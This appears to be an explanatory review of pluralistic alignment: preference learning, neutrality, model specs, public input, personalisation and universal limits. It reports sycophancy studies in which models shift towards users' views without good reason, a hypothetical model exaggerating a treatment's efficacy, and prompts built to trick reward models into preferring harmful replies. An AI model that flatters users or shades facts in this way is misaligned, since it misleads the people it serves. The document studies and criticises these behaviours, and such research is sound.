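Some developers already have part of this information. The InstructGPT team knew which contractor ranked which answers, and the Community Alignment dataset also includes many people's judgments of the same replies.

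Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for data that does not identify the raters. The method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, and a wide range suggests that raters' choices conflict. They tested it on Anthropic data in which raters judged some pairs of answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. In one version of the method, differences between the texts explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77 per cent for the harmlessness data and only 53 per cent for the two combined.

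On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful reply the higher score 25 per cent of the time. Judging each reply by the low end of its range of scores reduced this to 20 or 13 per cent, depending on the version.

The conflict in that data came from the raters' instructions rather than their values, and the method cannot separate the two causes. Carelessness could equally produce a wide range. To identify the cause, developers would need to record who made each choice and under what instructions, and ask some people the same question twice.

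## Proposals for what a single model should do

Millions of people who disagree about abortion, immigration and speed limits use the same few assistants. No single answer can satisfy them all, so developers have to decide how an assistant should respond to questions on these topics. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems take account of people's differing values instead of an average of them. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. In Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions people accept in public debate at a given time. In steerable pluralism, the model adopts a requested viewpoint. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

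### One question, three aims

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies these aims to an imaginary debate about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

| Aim | What the model does | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
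| Overton | Presents all three positions in one reply | The reply includes the positions people support and no others |
| Steerable | Explains and follows a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | The reply is faithful to that priority |
| Distributional | Gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time | The model's shares match the residents' |

For the Overton aim, they suggest two measures:

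coverage = supported positions in the reply / all supported positions

validity = supported positions in the reply / all positions in the reply

A reply that lists ten positions, including all three that residents support, has 100 per cent coverage but only 30 per cent validity. A test of coverage alone would therefore reward long lists. Researchers also have to merge positions that differ only in wording, and decide who judges which positions people support or could reasonably defend.

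The steerable aim requires a model's answers to move closer to the group's actual answers, not just to change. When GPT-5.4 forecast how people in different countries would answer, most of the changes in its answers did not bring them closer to the survey results. Wu and Bodhwani suggest also testing questions on which groups barely differ. A faithful model's answers to these questions should barely change, while a model that relies on stereotypes may produce a false difference.

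The distributional aim is the easiest to measure because surveys supply the target, but it suits a simulation better than a conversation. A resident who asks once gets only one answer, so half of the residents, chosen at random, would hear only the case for broad expansion, and a fifth would hear only the case for keeping current access. The assistant could instead tell everyone the percentages, but that would not explain the reasons behind each position.

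### Whose judgements define success

Each aim also needs a named population. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent favour an option, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that predicts 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right. Its total variation distance is zero for the whole population and 0.6 for each group.

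Smaller groups reveal such errors but make the survey figures less certain. Dividing 1,000 respondents by five age bands, two sexes and four religions leaves an average of 25 people in each group. The margin of error for a figure near 50 per cent grows from about 3 percentage points to about 20.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an aim and a real population to compare the model with. Some studies tested more than one combination of aim and population, which gave 38 combinations in all. Eighteen of these concerned the distributional aim, 16 the steerable aim and only four the Overton aim. None of the four checked the range of views separately for a country or subgroup. This gap matters because people in Sweden and Jordan may disagree about which views on homosexuality are reasonable, as well as about which view is right.

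### Declining to take sides

An assistant could avoid choosing among the three aims by keeping its own opinion out of the conversation. OpenAI largely takes this approach in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the version of 29 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model approaches questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer which one they want to hear.

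Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character and values in a constitution, which it describes as the final authority on its vision for the model. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should still state plainly what clear evidence shows. Anthropic has also trained Claude since early 2024 to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree.

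On speed limits, a neutral model would explain how slower traffic affects deaths and journey times, and leave the user to weigh one against the other. Neutrality is harder to apply when people disagree about whether a question is open. In Pourdavood's test, most of Claude's replies about gender and family recommended one position outright. A parent who thinks homosexuality is wrong would not consider those replies neutral, though a carefully balanced reply might seem cruel to someone whose son had just come out.

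The wording of a question can also affect neutrality. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 prompts that covered 100 topics and varied in political slant. It found that the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. They sometimes expressed personal opinions, covered one side more fully than the other, or escalated the user's charged language. OpenAI designed the test itself, so the results depend on its definition of objectivity.

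Some tasks have no neutral answer. In one scenario that Anthropic used to compare models, a pricing decision set equal access against the survival of a business. Claude Opus 4 strongly favoured equity-based pricing, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit. A model can explain the conflict and ask which goal matters more, but if the user just wants a price, any figure will favour one goal to some extent.

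### Principles from the developer or the public

One clear advantage of written principles over a reward model is that people can read them and object. OpenAI has its models follow written rules and users' instructions rather than pursue their own idea of the public good. One reason it gives is that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what benefits society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

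OpenAI keeps part of that role under the Spec. A comparison of the August and October versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), sets out five levels of rules. Nothing in a conversation can override the top level. OpenAI adjusts the next level to the product or the user's age, developers can change the third, and users can change the fourth by explicit request. Context alone overrides the lowest level whenever it makes a different preference clear. OpenAI wants as many rules as possible at this level, to give users the most freedom. But it decides which level each rule belongs to, and most people probably never change a default.

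Broad principles can also leave hard cases unresolved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several rules already support the answers to many of the new examples. Such examples don't show what the model should do when its principles conflict. Models also don't always follow their principles. In an audit of 16 models, *SpecEval* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average score of 84 per cent on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 79 per cent on OpenAI's Spec. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, but OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes behaviour the company is still working towards.

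A developer could instead ask the public to supply the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They then compared a model trained on the rules that won broad support with one trained on principles from Anthropic. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Their political leanings were similar on questions from OpinionQA. Public participation may make the rules more legitimate without greatly changing whose opinions the model's answers resemble.

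Part of the reason may be that voting favours rules that few people oppose. Liberals and conservatives can both support a rule that a chatbot should be fair, but disagree about whether fairness requires treating everyone alike or helping those who have less. The vote would record agreement, but the developer would still have to decide what the rule means in a particular reply.

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Spec more than once. In an early pilot, about 1,000 people reviewed the company's models' behaviour and proposed rules, as Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports. The participants were not a representative group. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Their views mostly matched the Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they did not. Both times, OpenAI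 decided which suggestions to adopt. A binding vote would have given participants more power, but it would have needed a rule for combining their preferences, and every such rule has drawbacks.

### Adapting to each user

If people want different things from an assistant, it could learn each person's preferences. Wu and Bodhwani treat this as a separate aim from pluralism, because a model can predict one person's preferences accurately without representing anyone else's.

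Personalisation works best when the user has stated a preference. The new rules on context in OpenAI's Model Spec allow GPT to use memories of earlier conversations, but it must distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. In one example, a user who once asked GPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now asks for a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, because ordering the cake immediately would ignore the earlier request and refusing would apply it too strictly.

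Inferring someone's values from their country or age is risky. Even on religion and sexuality, most disagreement is between people in the same country. An assistant that assumed a Jordanian user held the average Jordanian view would often be wrong, and the user might never know it had made that assumption.

#### When adaptation becomes flattery

A different danger arises when the assistant knows what the user thinks. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) focuses mainly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is talking to it. Earlier research traced this tendency partly to training on human preferences, because raters sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with them to a correct one that does not.

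Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want lower speed limits and 40 per cent do not. Each resident tells an assistant their view, and the assistant agrees each time. Sixty per cent of its replies support lower limits, so they match the town's opinion perfectly by the distributional measure, even though no resident has heard an argument from the other side.

Vishwarupe and colleagues instead want assistants to do three things, which they call scoping, signalling and repair. If a user calls lower speed limits an attack on drivers, scoping means saying clearly that this is one view among several. Signalling means pointing out the conflict, for instance that people who live beside busy roads may care more about safety. Repair means changing position when the user offers a new argument or better evidence, but not when the user only repeats the claim more angrily.

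A small test used 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models tended to shift towards the user's view and scored poorly on whether they had good reasons for shifting. The test supports the concern about those two models, which developers have since replaced. Someone also had to decide which reasons were good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about this too.

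There is also the practical objection that someone who asks for help with a letter opposing a new speed limit may not want a paragraph in its favour. Under the October 2026 Spec, GPT must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that suggests a compromise, in which GPT can raise information or consequences the user may have overlooked but should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant following this rule might write the letter, then add that the council will probably ask about accidents near the school.

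### Using several models

Another approach is to use several models instead of expecting one to represent everyone. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects a large model to several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The large model can summarise all their responses, select one, or combine their probabilities, depending on which of the three aims applies.

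Using small models to represent communities makes the choice of communities visible, but someone still has to choose them. If every small model counts equally, adding a second model for the same viewpoint doubles that viewpoint's influence, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Weighting the models by population would correct this only if the communities did not overlap. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can recover a viewpoint that none of the models represents.

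People could also choose among competing assistants with different values, and to some extent they already can. When Anthropic tested models on more than 300,000 scenarios involving conflicts between values, the models often made noticeably different choices. Competition would reduce the influence of any one developer. But if people mostly chose the assistant that agreed with them, the result would be much like having one assistant that flatters everyone. In some countries, the government would also decide which assistants were available.

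### When many people are wrong

All three forms of pluralism give some weight to what people already think. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that people's existing views are the wrong target, because common preferences can be harmful or based on mistakes. For example, people in rich countries tend to underestimate how many of the world's children have been vaccinated. People also say they want honest and accurate answers but rate flattering ones higher.

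One proposal is a fixed minimum standard that applies everywhere, with room for different values above it. The model would aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt its language and conventions to local custom and help people make different trade-offs, such as between safety and speed, but it could not help someone arrange a bribe, even in a country where bribery is normal.

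Under this scheme, a model may not sacrifice honesty for good results. Otherwise, a model trained to improve patients' health might exaggerate how well a treatment works, because confident patients are more likely to take their medicine. Unlike sycophancy, this exaggeration would be meant to help the patient rather than to win the patient's approval.

The argument is strongest on factual matters. If most people in a town wrongly believed that slower traffic had no effect on deaths, an assistant should not repeat the error in proportion to its popularity. But correcting factual errors does not settle subjective questions, so the minimum standard leaves most disagreements measured in values surveys unresolved. Kazeev and Phan expect this, since they leave subjective trade-offs to pluralism.

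Kazeev and Phan have more difficulty with the values they want to rule out. They claim that some values lead societies to fail, but the causes of a society's failure are much harder to establish than its vaccination rate. They also need to explain what lawfulness means in countries where the law is unjust. Some countries punish homosexuality, for instance, so requiring obedience to local law would build one side of a moral dispute into the minimum standard. Kazeev and Phan answer that lawfulness means having rules that apply predictably to everyone, not approving of every law. This definition gives a reason to rule out bribery, but a harsh law can also apply predictably to everyone.

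They also make a concession to existing opinion, because an assistant that refused to write any sales pitch would lose its users. They would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. The assistant's standard of honesty should be higher than society's but not absolute, and how much higher is a matter of judgement.

Still, their central point is correct. Popularity does not make a view right, and that includes views that developers like. A large Swedish majority in favour of tolerance does not prove that tolerance is right, any more than a large Jordanian majority against it proves that it is wrong. Anyone who wants Claude to defend tolerance in both countries needs a moral argument, such as one about harm or equal rights, rather than a survey.

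### People outside the conversation

An assistant's answers affect other people as well as the person using it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what happens when one person acts on another's behalf. An AI system can go wrong because its objective is badly specified, because people cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at others' expense. A system could avoid the first two problems and still have the third.

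LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to suggest where police should patrol. If the records reflect biased policing, the software repeats the bias. The people living under the extra patrols are the most affected by this bias but have the least opportunity to correct it. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

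Under the Model Spec, OpenAI, developers and users can all give the model instructions. If GPT drafts a haulage company's campaign against a speed limit, a resident whose street would become busier without the limit cannot give GPT instructions. Under the October version, GPT should still consider the people its work affects, and it needs explicit permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms allow. The user gives that permission, however, and the resident has no say in it.

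LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem, which institutions should manage by letting affected people challenge decisions. The other proposals mostly leave this out, though such an institution would also have to decide who counts as affected and how much influence each person should have.

#### Limits that hold for everyone

Nearly every proposal includes some limits that users cannot remove, because assistants also affect other people. No form of pluralism requires an assistant to help with persecution just because a group wants it. OpenAI's red lines prohibit uses such as terrorism, child abuse, persecution and mass surveillance, and the October revision left them unchanged.

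The less extreme limits are more debatable. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model could write a persuasive speech for a candidate but not tailor political persuasion to a particular person or demographic group. In one example, a father of two gave his age and his interest in AI policy and asked the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model could offer general arguments for the other side, but not arguments designed around him. Otherwise, anyone could get a personalised message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

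In another pair of examples, someone wanted an advertisement for a flatmate. The model was supposed to refuse to write "no white people" but agree to write "no parents". Many people would draw the same line, but it still reflects a judgement about which kinds of exclusion are wrong. A developer who sets a universal limit applies a moral position to everyone, including those who reject it.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

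Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. A tool that estimates public opinion should reproduce the actual percentages, while a tool for a citizens' assembly might deliberately give more space to a neglected argument. The two can differ without either having failed, provided their designers state what they intended. Most disputes in this debate involve both an empirical and a moral question.

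| Proposal | Empirical question | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Present a range of views | Do people hold these views, and does the reply include them? | Which views are reasonable enough to include? |
| Match a population | How close are the model's answers to the population's? | Should a view's popularity affect what a model tells someone? |
| Stay neutral | Does the model treat both sides evenly? | On which questions should it be neutral? |
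| Ask the public | Who took part, and did their rules change the model's behaviour? | Who deserves a say, and how much? |
| Adapt to each user | Does adaptation make people less aware of other views? | When should a model raise a view that the user doesn't want to hear? |
| Set universal limits | Does the limit prevent the harm? | Which harms justify refusing a request? |

People may think they disagree about morality when they expect different consequences. One person might support personalised assistants, expecting them to help people express their own views, while another opposes them, expecting them to make people more dogmatic. Researchers could test these predictions by randomly giving some people an assistant that adapts to their opinions and others one that also presents the best opposing argument. After a few months, the researchers could ask participants in both groups to explain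 a view they reject, and have people who hold that view judge whether the explanation is fair.
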